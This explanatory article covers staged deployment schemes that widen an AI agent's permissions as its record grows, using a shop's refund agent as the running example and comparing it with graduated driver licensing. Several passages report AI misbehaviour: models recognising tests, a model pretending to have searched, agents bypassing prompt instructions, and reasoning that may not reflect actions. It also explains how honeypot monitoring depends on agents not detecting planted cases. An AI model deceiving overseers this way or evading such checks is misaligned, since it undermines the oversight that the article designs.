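# Probationary and staged deployment: widening an AI agent's permissions as its record grows

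## What is a probationary or staged deployment scheme?

A staged deployment scheme gives an automated system few permissions at first, adds more as its record grows, and removes them when it fails. It is also called "probationary deployment", after the trial period that many employers set for new staff. Developers and governments now recommend such schemes for AI agents. An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending an email, changing a database record, or paying out money.

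Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle its refunds. For the first few weeks, the agent reads each complaint and drafts a refund, and an employee checks the draft and sends it. Next, the agent issues refunds itself, but only after an employee clicks "approve". If that goes well, the agent pays refunds of up to $50 without prior review and passes anything larger to an employee. Later, the shop raises the limit to $500.

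The example is invented but close to industry advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for companies building their first agents, lists large refunds among the actions that a human should oversee until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. This advice leaves open the hard questions of how much confidence is enough and where the shop should get it.

### The parts of a scheme

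The refund agent passes through four stages. Each stage has its permissions, which are the actions the agent may take, with limits on such things as amount, time and need for approval. The shop collects evidence during each stage. As long as employees see every refund, the obvious measure is the correction rate, the share of the agent's refunds that they reject or change. Once the agent pays $50 refunds alone, no employee corrects them, so the shop has to rely on complaints and audits of a sample, which give it less evidence at about the point where mistakes start to cost significant amounts of money.

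A promotion rule sets the record an agent needs to move to the next stage. The shop might require a correction rate below 1% over 2,000 refunds, though these numbers are placeholders and any particular threshold is hard to defend. A demotion rule specifies what sends the agent back a stage or stops it altogether. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, a 2026 design for agents that repair computer networks, has stages much like the shop's. In that design, a pattern of human overrides triggers an automatic review and possibly a demotion.

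Someone other than the agent should apply these rules. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for agents that earn autonomy skill by skill, requires a recorded human authorisation for every promotion but makes demotion automatic when quality drops. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent must not be able to decide on its own what counts as evidence. If the shop's agent also writes the log of its refunds, a promotion based on that log alone would rest on the agent's own account of its work.

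The rules also need a default for when there is little evidence. Under probation, the agent stays at its current stage. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) argues that progress between stages should depend on demonstrated reliability, not assumed readiness. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has accused the company of favouring the opposite default. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that an OpenAI post praising "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and learning from their use, pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Two schemes with identical stages can work very differently if one treats missing evidence as a reason to wait and the other treats it as permission to proceed.

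### Why testing before release is not enough

Even thorough testing can miss rare failures, which is one reason not to release the agent at the $500 limit on day one, although that would be simpler. If each refund carries an independent chance *p* of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* refunds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, a test of 500 refunds has about a 5% chance of revealing a mistake, while a shop that processes 50,000 refunds has a better than 99% chance of encountering one.

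Language models have this problem on a much larger scale, since they answer billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial remedy in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each test query would produce the bad behaviour if someone asked it many times, then extrapolate from the ten worst queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is a real advance on counting failures in a test set, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for anyone setting a refund limit, and the method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries.

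Tests before release often don't match the situations an agent will meet in use. Customers will bring a refund agent problems such as half-used gift cards and orders placed by a relative who has since died, and testers won't have thought of them all. Models can also often recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had one of OpenAI's models sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

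The same researchers offer what looks like the best defence of pre-release testing so far. They take real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. Where misbehaviour rates later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts covering the same categories. But it underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues also concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

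A more basic limit for the refund agent is that the method replays past use, and nobody has yet let the agent pay $500 alone, so there is no record of such payments to replay. Simulation can make each stage safer to enter, but the agent still has to go through the stage to gain the experience it is meant to produce.

Official guidance takes a similar view. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends gradual rollout because developers cannot test every outcome beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, beginning with clearly defined, low-risk tasks.

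Staging takes up staff time and delays the benefits of a system that may have been good enough from the start. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, allots 30 to 60% of planned effort to validation at the tier where humans review every output. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that rigorous monitoring of high-stakes tasks can cost enough to make a human worker the cheaper choice. If a shop's employees take as long to check a refund as to write one, the shop has gained nothing yet and is counting on later stages to make the effort worthwhile.

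The trial can also cause harm. The shop can avoid this for a while by using shadow mode, in which the agent works on real complaints but its decisions have no effect. However, shadow mode cannot show how customers respond to the agent's decisions or whether fraudsters learn to exploit the agent. To find that out, the shop has to let the agent make real payments, and some of them will be wrong.

### Exposure, permissions and supervision

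Giving an agent "more autonomy" can mean at least three things: more exposure, more permissions or less supervision. Exposure is how much real use the system gets, measured in users, traffic, vehicles or miles. Permissions are what it may do, and supervision is how much of its work a person checks. A robotaxi company, for instance, can separately decide to add cars, open new streets or take the human supervisor out of the vehicle.

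Exposure is the easiest of the three to overlook. Suppose the shop tries its agent, with the $50 limit, on 100 refunds a day. The trial goes well, so the shop opens the agent to all customers, which means 10,000 refunds a day. The agent still pays refunds of up to $50 without anyone checking them first, and a scheme that tracks only the refund limit would record no promotion. But the most the agent can pay out in a day has risen from $5,000 to $500,000, and a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 refunds now happens about once a day instead of once in a hundred days.

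Permissions and supervision come apart too. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can do nothing except call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools and regularly stops to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has narrow permissions and little supervision; the other has the reverse. (They call the range of possible action "agency" and keep the word "autonomy" for independence from the user.)

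An agent's skill does not determine how much it should be permitted to do by itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that can find and repair gaps in a company's data without help. The company still has a human approve the consequential repairs, because a badly chosen one can corrupt other data downstream. The company could also be stricter and have the same agent only recommend repairs, which people would then carry out.

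Permissions can also widen in ways that no spending limit captures, such as by allowing longer tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time, if errors are independent. A good record on simple refunds is therefore rather weak evidence of how the agent will handle a refund that involves the courier, the warehouse and the customer's bank.

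The shop should therefore avoid widening everything at once. If it admits all customers and raises the limit to $500 in the same week, and complaints then double, it will not know which change to undo.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues made the best-known attempt to put supervision on a scale. They define five levels by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system. They say developers can choose the level deliberately, whatever the agent's ability.

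| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | A request or approval before the agent acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the agent | Handover of work in both directions, and a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
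| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions that the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

An employee who sends the refunds that the agent has drafted is roughly an operator. Once the agent pays up to $50 alone and refers the rest, the employee is an approver. If the limit then rises to $500, the employee is still an approver, even though the agent can now pay out ten times as much without asking. The level stays the same because the scale measures the user's involvement and leaves out the agent's tools and surroundings. A scheme built on the five roles alone would therefore fail to register the increase, which is the step the shop has most reason to worry about.

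The larger gap for anyone designing a probation is the lack of conditions for moving between levels. *The Digital Apprentice* makes this point about such taxonomies in general, and is one of the few recent proposals that include rules for promoting agents.

Feng and colleagues propose two things that come close to a rule. One is an autonomy certificate, in which an outside body states the highest level at which a given agent may operate in a given environment. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again. The other is an "assisted evaluation", in which testers run the agent on benchmark tasks with no help, then add user involvement round by round until it passes a set threshold. The involvement it needed determines its level. A certificate caps an agent's level but provides no way to earn a higher one through good service, and an assisted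 evaluation measures how much help the agent needs on benchmark tasks, not on the shop's own. The shop could not use either to decide what record on its own refunds would justify the move from $50 to $500, or what should reverse it.

### Finding out whether the system is good enough, or making it so

The definition of a probationary scheme depends partly on its purpose. A trial can test whether the system is already good enough or give it time to become so. OpenAI's guide does not separate these purposes: human intervention early in deployment helps improve the agent by identifying failures and uncovering edge cases, and oversight of risky actions continues until confidence in the agent grows, which is a way of judging it.

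The shop should not change the agent while judging it. A change to the model, instructions or tools produces a somewhat different agent, and the old record may no longer apply to it. Failures count against promotion. The trial should end as soon as there is enough evidence to decide whether to promote the agent, since waiting longer has drawbacks and the shop would learn little more that it needs to know.

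Probation meant to improve the agent calls for nearly the opposite approach. The shop should change the agent during the period, using its failures to find what needs repair. It should seek out awkward cases instead of typical ones, and it should not average the correction rate over the whole period, because the early errors belong to a version that no longer exists. An agent with a fixed model and no memory is no more skilled at its ten-thousandth refund than at its first. A minimum period of service makes sense for a learner driver, who improves with practice, but it won't improve such an agent unless someone uses the time to change it.

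Many real trials mix the two. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. One OpenAI employee welcomed the decision to take down a popular system even though it somewhat slowed internal progress.

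The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes that remark in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* but is more guarded. He thinks the approach can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. If they just keep patching the latest symptom, he compares the result to sitting on a time bomb.

The refund shop can have the same problem on a small scale. If it repairs the agent after every bad refund and then tests it on those same refunds, a pass shows only that the repairs worked. To learn whether kinds of mistakes it hasn't seen yet have become rarer, the shop needs to test the agent on new refunds and leave it unchanged in the meantime.

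## How do promotion schemes for AI agents work?

Before the shop raises its agent's limit from $50 to $500, it needs a rule for deciding whether the agent's record of past refunds justifies the increase. *The Digital Apprentice*, by Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of Pheo Inc, contains such a rule, as does a point-scoring design from Amazon's cloud-computing business. An industry body and the government of Singapore have published broader frameworks that partly overlap with these. All four are proposals, and none reports how often promoted agents later failed. The best available check is therefore to work out how the rules would apply to particular agents.

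### A promotion rule built on corrections

*The Digital Apprentice* promotes an agent one skill at a time, so the shop's agent could pay out on lost parcels by itself while it still only drafts refunds for damaged goods. Each skill starts in an "observe-only" state, in which the agent studies how people do the work and produces nothing. In the "sandbox" state it writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews every one. In the "draft" state its outputs are meant for real use, but a person must approve each one before it takes effect. In the "autonomous" state the agent acts alone, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

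To leave observe-only, a skill needs only a person's recorded authorisation after a set number of sessions. The two later promotions depend on the correction rate. The scheme divides the agent's outputs on a skill into consecutive windows of equal size and calculates, for each window *W*,

ρ(*W*) = corrected outputs in *W* ÷ all outputs in *W*.

A skill moves up at window *t* only if a person authorises the move and the record meets these conditions:

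- C1: ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃). The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2: ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ. The correction rate is at or below a fixed ceiling.
- Q1: If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the window's outputs reach an acceptable score.

Suppose the shop has no scorer and uses windows of 100 refunds with a 2% ceiling on the correction rate (both numbers are invented). Over four windows, employees correct 9, 6, 3 and then 1 of the agent's drafts. The latest rate, 1%, is below both the ceiling and the 9% rate from three windows earlier, so a manager may now authorise the promotion.

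Read literally, the rule would keep an agent that makes no mistakes in the sandbox permanently. Its correction rate is zero in every window, so the rate can never fall and the agent never meets C1. The manager cannot override this, because the formula requires both C1 and the manager's authorisation.

Agents that are good and steady but not flawless have a milder version of the same problem. If an agent's true correction rate is a constant 1%, a window of 100 has about a 35% chance of containing fewer corrections than the window three places earlier. Its promotion then depends largely on luck, while an agent that improves from 30% to 2% passes easily. C1 is a reasonable sign that an apprentice is learning, but the shop mainly wants to know whether the agent is good enough. Changing "lower than" to "no higher than" would let the flawless agent pass C1, but it would probably be better to drop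 C1 and require the correction rate to stay under the ceiling for several windows in a row.

Under this design, the agent also changes while it is being evaluated. Each correction goes into a store of past decisions that the agent consults on later tasks, so its behaviour can shift within hours. As a result, only the last of the four windows covers an agent much like the one the manager is about to promote.

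Weber and Taneja's rule gives a value only for the three-window gap and leaves the window size, the ceiling and the scorer's thresholds open. Different jobs do need different values, but the shop still has to choose its own placeholders, as it did before. Weber and Taneja also acknowledge that a low correction rate can come from reviewers who have stopped checking carefully, which no choice of threshold would fix.

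Their pilot measured output quality. They gave one language model 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had another model grade its answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as faithfulness to approved sources and a clear next step. The average grade was 0.717 with plain retrieval from an expert's documents, and 0.957 after they had turned those documents into explicit guides to the expert's method and style. That is a large gain, if one trusts a single AI judge and a comparison without confidence intervals. But they reported no promotions, so the pilot cannot show whether the rule picks out the skills that are ready.

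### A weighted score with a safety floor

In AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, staff at Amazon's cloud business describe a scheme that gives each agent a single score from 0 to 100. The score covers the agent's last 50 actions (whether so few can justify a promotion is a separate question) and combines five measures:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency.

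A score based on five measures places the agent in one of four tiers. Accuracy measures whether the agent completes tasks correctly, and safety measures whether it stays within its boundaries. Consistency falls when its pattern of tool use drifts, and efficiency falls when it retries needlessly. Compliance covers how well it reasons before acting and whether it respects guardrails.

| Tier | Score band | Score needed for promotion into the tier | Permissions |
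|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | None; every agent starts here | Reading and listing only |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Adds writing; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Executing and modifying; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access; audits happen afterwards |

For promotion, an agent's score must stay more than five points above the bottom of the band for an entire window. The threshold for demotion is the bottom of the band.

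Suppose the refund agent starts in T1, where it can look up orders but change nothing. It holds a score of 60 for a full window and moves to T2, where it can issue refunds, with an employee approving the risky ones. The shop improves the agent's instructions, and the agent now scores 80 for accuracy, 90 for safety, 75 for consistency, 80 for compliance and 60 for efficiency. The weighted total is 20 + 18 + 15 + 16 + 9 = 78, which is above 76, so the agent enters T3 after another full window.

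Then its accuracy drops from 80 to 60, and the total falls to 73. The agent stays in T3, although a T2 agent with the same score could not move up to T3. If consistency then drops from 75 to 60, the total falls to 70 and the agent goes back to T2.

The five-point gap stops an agent on the boundary from switching back and forth, an example of hysteresis. The gap looks wide enough to absorb ordinary chance variation. If each of the five measures were the share of passes in 50 independent trials, with a true pass rate of 90%, the total would have a standard deviation of about two points. The swings would be larger if one bad action lowered several measures at once, as a botched refund easily might.

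A weakness of the first promotion is that an agent earns permission to write with a score based entirely on reading and listing. Fifty accurate look-ups provide little evidence of how the agent will issue refunds. The consistency measure may also lower a newly promoted agent's score, since using its new tools would change its pattern of tool use.

The larger problem with any weighted average is that a high score in one area can hide a low score in another. An agent that scored zero on safety and had perfect marks on everything else would total 80, more than enough for T3. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum safety score and demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its total.

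The post gives no value for this safety floor, though it can decide whether an agent is promoted. The share of proposed actions that operators reject limits the safety score, so a 30% rejection rate caps it at 70. If employees rejected 30% of the refund agent's proposals in T2, its total could still be as high as 94, which would move it to T3 unless the safety floor were above 70. The rejections would probably lower its accuracy too, but the shop should not have to rely on that.

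The scheme sets no minimum for accuracy. If accuracy is the share of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets 14% of refunds wrong and is otherwise perfect scores 96.5. That is enough for T4, where it has full access and people check its work only afterwards. A $5 mistake also counts the same as a $500 one under the published weights.

AWS makes a stronger case for how the scheme enforces its tiers. A gateway outside the agent's process checks every tool request, including details such as the amount, and refuses any that the access rules do not permit. In T1, one of those rules forbids all writing, executing and deleting. Promotion removes this rule and demotion restores it. The gateway also hides forbidden tools, so an agent in T1 sees only two tools.

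IMDA similarly advises blocking a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it, because an agent can forget or bypass instructions in its prompt. A fraudster might persuade the refund agent that a $600 payment is justified, but the gateway would still block it.

AWS also inserts invented cases with known right answers, which it calls honeypots, into a small share of real traffic. The system checks whether the agent uses the expected tools in the expected order. These checks provide evidence even after employees have stopped reviewing each refund. They work only while the agent cannot tell a planted case from a real one. Williams and colleagues found that a model could pick out conventional tests, which suggests that disguising the planted cases will take some care.

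Every change to the agent's prompt, settings or tools triggers new tests before release. These include attempts to trick the agent with hidden instructions, and a single unauthorised tool call during these attempts blocks the new version. The post does not say whether a version that passes keeps the old version's tier. If it does, the new version starts with permissions based on the old version's record.

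### Minimum periods and sign-offs

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, gives its levels human job titles. Josh Woodruff, a research fellow at the alliance, wrote it for companies that want to treat agents somewhat like new staff. An Intern observes and reports. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out only with approval. A Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal works autonomously within an approved domain. At each promotion, an agent has to pass five gates, with requirements that grow with the level: performance, security validation, business value, incident record and sign-off.

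| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Security tests | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | No bar | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Technical owner, business owner |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Above 95% | Adds penetration testing | Adds the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Above 99% | Adds adversarial testing | Adds the risk committee |

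The framework lists refunds within set limits as work for a Senior. The shop's agent would therefore read complaints for at least two weeks, then draft refunds for at least four before paying any. It could become a Principal after 14 weeks at the earliest.

These minimums are set in weeks, not refunds, so the amount of evidence behind a promotion depends on how busy the shop is. A small shop whose agent drafts 20 refunds in four weeks would meet the 95% bar if employees accepted all 20. A large shop's agent might draft 20,000 in the same period. The framework would treat the two records alike, although the larger one is far stronger evidence.

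The order of the security tests is also odd, because adversarial testing becomes compulsory only for a Principal. The shop's agent could pay customers for eight weeks before anyone had to test how it responds to deliberate deception. Penetration testing may find some of the same weaknesses, but AWS's rule of running adversarial cases before every release seems safer for any agent that handles money.

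The framework's only evidence of outcomes is a story about one unnamed healthcare IT team. Its agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then became a Junior, and the team approved more than 95% of its recommendations without modification. The story ends before the agent takes any action without approval, so it provides no evidence about the promotion to that level, which carries most of the risk. Woodruff's company, MassiveScale.AI, offers paid services such as training and certification to organisations that adopt the framework, which is a reason to want stronger evidence than an anecdote.

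The 95% figure is ambiguous in any case. The Cloud Security Alliance treats a high acceptance rate as a reason to promote an agent, while IMDA warns that people who rarely reject or modify an agent's actions may be rubber-stamping them. Either reading can be correct, and to tell which one applies, the shop would need another check, such as planting mistakes or reviewing a sample a second time.

### Permissions that depend on the stakes

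IMDA's framework, which Singapore launched in January 2026 and revised in May, recommends rolling agents out gradually by user, tool and system. It has no scores or fixed levels of permission, and it doesn't specify what record an agent needs before the next step. It recommends that organisations limit an agent according to how bad a mistake would be, how likely it is, and whether someone could reverse it. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

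One of its case studies shows how far this differs from earned autonomy. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether the action was reversible, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

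The agent does not earn permission to change security settings by resetting passwords correctly, no matter how many it resets. Dayos says it will reconsider that limit as safeguards improve, so the decision depends at least as much on the safeguards as on the agent's record. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate, so it cannot show whether Dayos set the right limits.

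GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, delayed wider access to coding agents until its controls were in place. It first gave the agents to its own employees, for use on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging, set up a route to approved tools and had testers attack the safeguards. It is now extending access to other agencies, and contractors are to follow.

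The shop can combine these approaches with a promotion rule. It can set a maximum based on the stakes, say $500, that no record will raise, and use the agent's record to decide how quickly the agent reaches it.

### One skill or the whole agent

The schemes differ in what they promote, which can matter more than the choice of threshold. *The Digital Apprentice* promotes a skill, while AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance promote the whole agent.

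Suppose the shop handles 2,000 refunds a month. Employees correct 1% of the agent's drafts on the 1,900 routine claims and 40% of its drafts on the 100 that involve gift cards. Overall, they accept just over 97% of the drafts, which is above the alliance's 95% acceptance bar. If the shop therefore promotes the agent for all claims, the agent will get about 40 gift-card refunds wrong every month with nobody checking them first. If the shop applied the bar to gift-card claims separately, they would stay under review.

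The drawback of promoting skills separately is that each one has to build its own record. If promotion depends on comparing four windows of 100 claims each, routine claims would produce enough evidence in about a week, but gift-card claims would take four months. If the shop also separates gift cards by brand, some categories may never fill a window. The shop also has to decide which skill a mixed claim belongs to, and customers' problems may not fit the categories that make performance easiest to measure.

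A shop that uses AWS's design can get a similar result by splitting the work between two agents, each with its own score and tools. When one agent delegates an action to another, AWS applies the lowest tier in the chain. A gift-card agent on probation therefore cannot use the permissions of a trusted agent for routine claims, whichever of the two delegates the action.

### Who decides on a promotion

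In AWS's design, an agent changes tier based on a sustained score, and the post doesn't mention human sign-off. *The Digital Apprentice* requires both the agent's track record and a person's authorisation. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for two to four approvals, depending on the level.

Automatic promotion is quick and treats every agent alike, but any flaw in the score carries over into promotion decisions. Part of AWS's score depends on the reasons the agent gives before acting. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted, so an agent could gain points for explanations that had little to do with its decisions. A manager can also consider facts that no score includes, such as that the trial fell in a quiet month or that the fraud team has just found a new scam.

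Requiring human approval also creates work. If the shop's agent has 20 skills and each needs three authorisations to become autonomous, someone has to make 60 decisions, and more after any demotion. That person will probably end up clicking through many of them with little thought. MSD, a drug company in one of IMDA's case studies, reduces the work by giving agents with little agency a light review, while those with more agency need an impact assessment or a review by the company's systems architects.

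For the refund agent, requiring human approval seems worth the delay before it starts making unsupervised payments and before any large increase in its limit. If the manager is slow, employees only check refunds a little longer than necessary, whereas if the score is wrong and nobody checks what it is based on, the shop loses money and may not notice for weeks. The case for requiring approval is weaker for small, reversible steps, where a mistaken promotion does little harm and a demotion can undo it.

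### One score or several bars

An organization that weights its measures has to specify how much accuracy it would trade for speed. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, an agent must pass all five gates, so an excellent return on investment cannot make up for a critical incident. *The Digital Apprentice* also requires every condition to hold, though its optional scorer may combine several qualities into one number.

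A team that tracks only an agent's mean grade might miss a problem worth investigating. When Weber and Taneja moved the agent in their pilot to unfamiliar topics, its mean grade fell only from 0.957 to 0.930. But its grade for giving a clear, realistic next step fell to 0.770, and its grade for staying within safe limits was 0.870.

Separate bars have the opposite fault of holding back good agents, because each bar is another chance to fail. If an agent that deserves promotion has a 95% chance of clearing each of five independent bars, it has only a 77% chance of clearing them all. The shop should therefore keep separate bars for failures that good results elsewhere can't make up for, such as paying the wrong person or exposing a customer's data, and use an average for things like speed and needless retries.

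## Do graduated licences, probation and apprenticeship work for people?

New drivers, new employees and trainee doctors also get their permissions in steps. Graduated driving licences have the best evidence behind them of the three. They reduce crashes among the youngest drivers, though apparently more by keeping them off the road than by making them better drivers.

### How a graduated licence works

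Graduated driver licensing has three stages. A learner drives only under supervision. In the intermediate stage, the new driver may drive unsupervised, but not late at night or with a car full of friends. A full licence removes these limits.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2008), in *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure*, describe a model scheme for US states. The learner gets a permit at 16 or later, holds it for at least six months and completes 30 to 50 hours of supervised practice. An intermediate stage then lasts until 18, with a night restriction from 9 or 10 p.m. and at most one teenage passenger. Actual laws vary a good deal. Nine states require a 12-month learner period and 36 require at least six months, according to North Carolina Health News (2026). Maine requires 70 hours of practice, according to IIHS's *Graduated licensing calculator*.

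Northern Ireland began the United Kingdom's first graduated driving licence scheme on 1 October 2026. Learners must now spend at least six months learning before they take the practical test (LBC, *What are the driving licence restrictions coming into force this week?*, 2026). For six months after passing, drivers under 24 face limits on carrying young passengers between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. The scheme also widens new drivers' permissions in one respect, by dropping an old rule that limited all drivers to 45 mph in their first year (Auto Express, *Graduated driving licence scheme launched in the UK*, 2026).

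A driver's promotion depends mostly on time served and a test. Many US schemes also require a clean record, but most drivers have one. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) reports crash rates for new drivers in North Carolina. Under the graduated scheme, 12.3% of those who got their licence at 16 crashed within six months of starting to drive alone, against 5.3% of new drivers aged 25 to 54. So about 88% of the riskier group and 95% of the safer group had no crash in those six months, and a crash-free record raises the odds that a driver belongs to the safer group by a factor of only 1.08.

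### Fewer crashes at 16, and perhaps more at 18

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, reviewed 34 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. Their searches ended in 2009. All 34 studies reported reductions in crashes. The programmes differed too much to pool the results, but in the five studies with comparable figures, the crash rate of 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year (range 8% to 27%).

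Studies of US state laws suggest that stricter graduated licensing schemes prevent more fatal crashes. In *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, which covers 1996 to 2007, states with laws rated "good" had fatal crash rates 30% lower among 15- to 17-year-olds than states with laws rated "poor". The analysis used the crash rates of drivers aged 30 to 59 to control for other changes on the roads. Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey (2005), in *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities*, estimated that graduated licensing reduced traffic deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds by at least 5.6% on average.

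A scheme could achieve all this and still only postpone deaths until drivers are older. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, therefore looked at older teenagers too. They used quarterly counts of fatal crashes from every state between 1986 and 2007 to compare periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when it restricted neither.

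| Driver's age | Fatal crashes per 100,000 people per year | Rate under strong schemes relative to no scheme (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) |
| 16 to 19 combined | | 0.97 (0.92–1.03) |

Strong schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 12% more at 18. Because 18-year-olds have more fatal crashes to begin with, the rise cancels most of the fall. At the average rates in the table, that means about seven fewer fatal crashes per 100,000 people at 16 and between five and six more at 18.

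The rise at 18 may have happened because some teenagers waited until then to get a licence, since most US schemes cover only younger drivers, or because the restrictions left 18-year-olds with less practice. But the rise itself is doubtful, and the evidence for the fall at 16 is much stronger. Dee and colleagues found no later increase in deaths. Foss and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2011 study, report that newer studies have mostly found neither more crashes at 18 nor many more people getting licences at that age.

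### Better driving or less driving?

Most of these results are rates per head of population, so they can improve just because fewer 16-year-olds drive. We can't tell whether the scheme produces better drivers without separating how much teenagers drive from how dangerously they drive, and nobody keeps good records of how much they drive.

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway found a way round this, based on earlier work on drunk drivers. They looked at crashes between two cars and counted how many involved two teenagers, a teenager and an adult, or two adults. Let *N* be the number of teenagers on the road relative to adults, and θ the risk that a teenager causes a crash relative to an adult's risk. If everyone mixes evenly in traffic, the three kinds of crash occur in the proportions

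teen–teen : teen–adult : adult–adult = *N*²θ : *N*(1 + θ) : 1.

Suppose there is one teenager on the road for every ten adults, and teenagers are three times as risky. For every 10,000 adult–adult crashes, there will be 4,000 teen–adult crashes and 300 teen–teen crashes. If a new law halves teenage driving, these fall to 2,000 and 75. If the law instead makes teenagers as safe as adults, they fall to 2,000 and 100. Only the number of teen–teen crashes differs, so that is the number to use to tell whether teenagers are driving less or driving more safely.

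Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) applied the method to police-reported crashes from 12 states between 1990 and 2005. They concluded that graduated licensing had reduced crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds by limiting how much they drove, mainly at night, and had not improved their driving. Nor did drivers who had gone through the scheme do better in later years. (The 2008 draft had tentatively reported a long-term improvement, which did not survive into the published version.)

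The weak point is the assumption that drivers mix evenly on the road. Teenagers who leave the same party at the same time are more likely to crash into one another than the formula predicts, and a night restriction may change how often that happens.

But other evidence points the same way. Gilpin's *Teen driver licensure provisions, licensing, and vehicular fatalities* (2019) studied the separate parts of these laws. According to a conference version, *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, a minimum age of 16½ for the intermediate licence reduced the number of licences by 34.9% and deaths by 14.0%. Deaths per licensed driver barely changed. Requiring supervised hours, the part most obviously meant to teach driving, was associated with 6.9% more deaths. That result is odd enough to need confirmation, but it doesn't support counting hours. The conference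 version also reports no effect of night restrictions on deaths, whereas Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway thought them the most effective part of the laws. The two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The North Carolina figures allow a rougher check, because they follow people from the day they could drive alone. Among those who started at 16, the share who crashed within three years fell from 43.2% before the scheme to 39.7% after it, a relative drop of about 8%. But the share fell by a similar proportion, from 22.4% to 20.5%, among new drivers aged 25 to 54, whom the scheme did not cover. In California, 16-year-olds did improve slightly relative to older beginners, though Foss and colleagues think the benefit lasted only a year or two.

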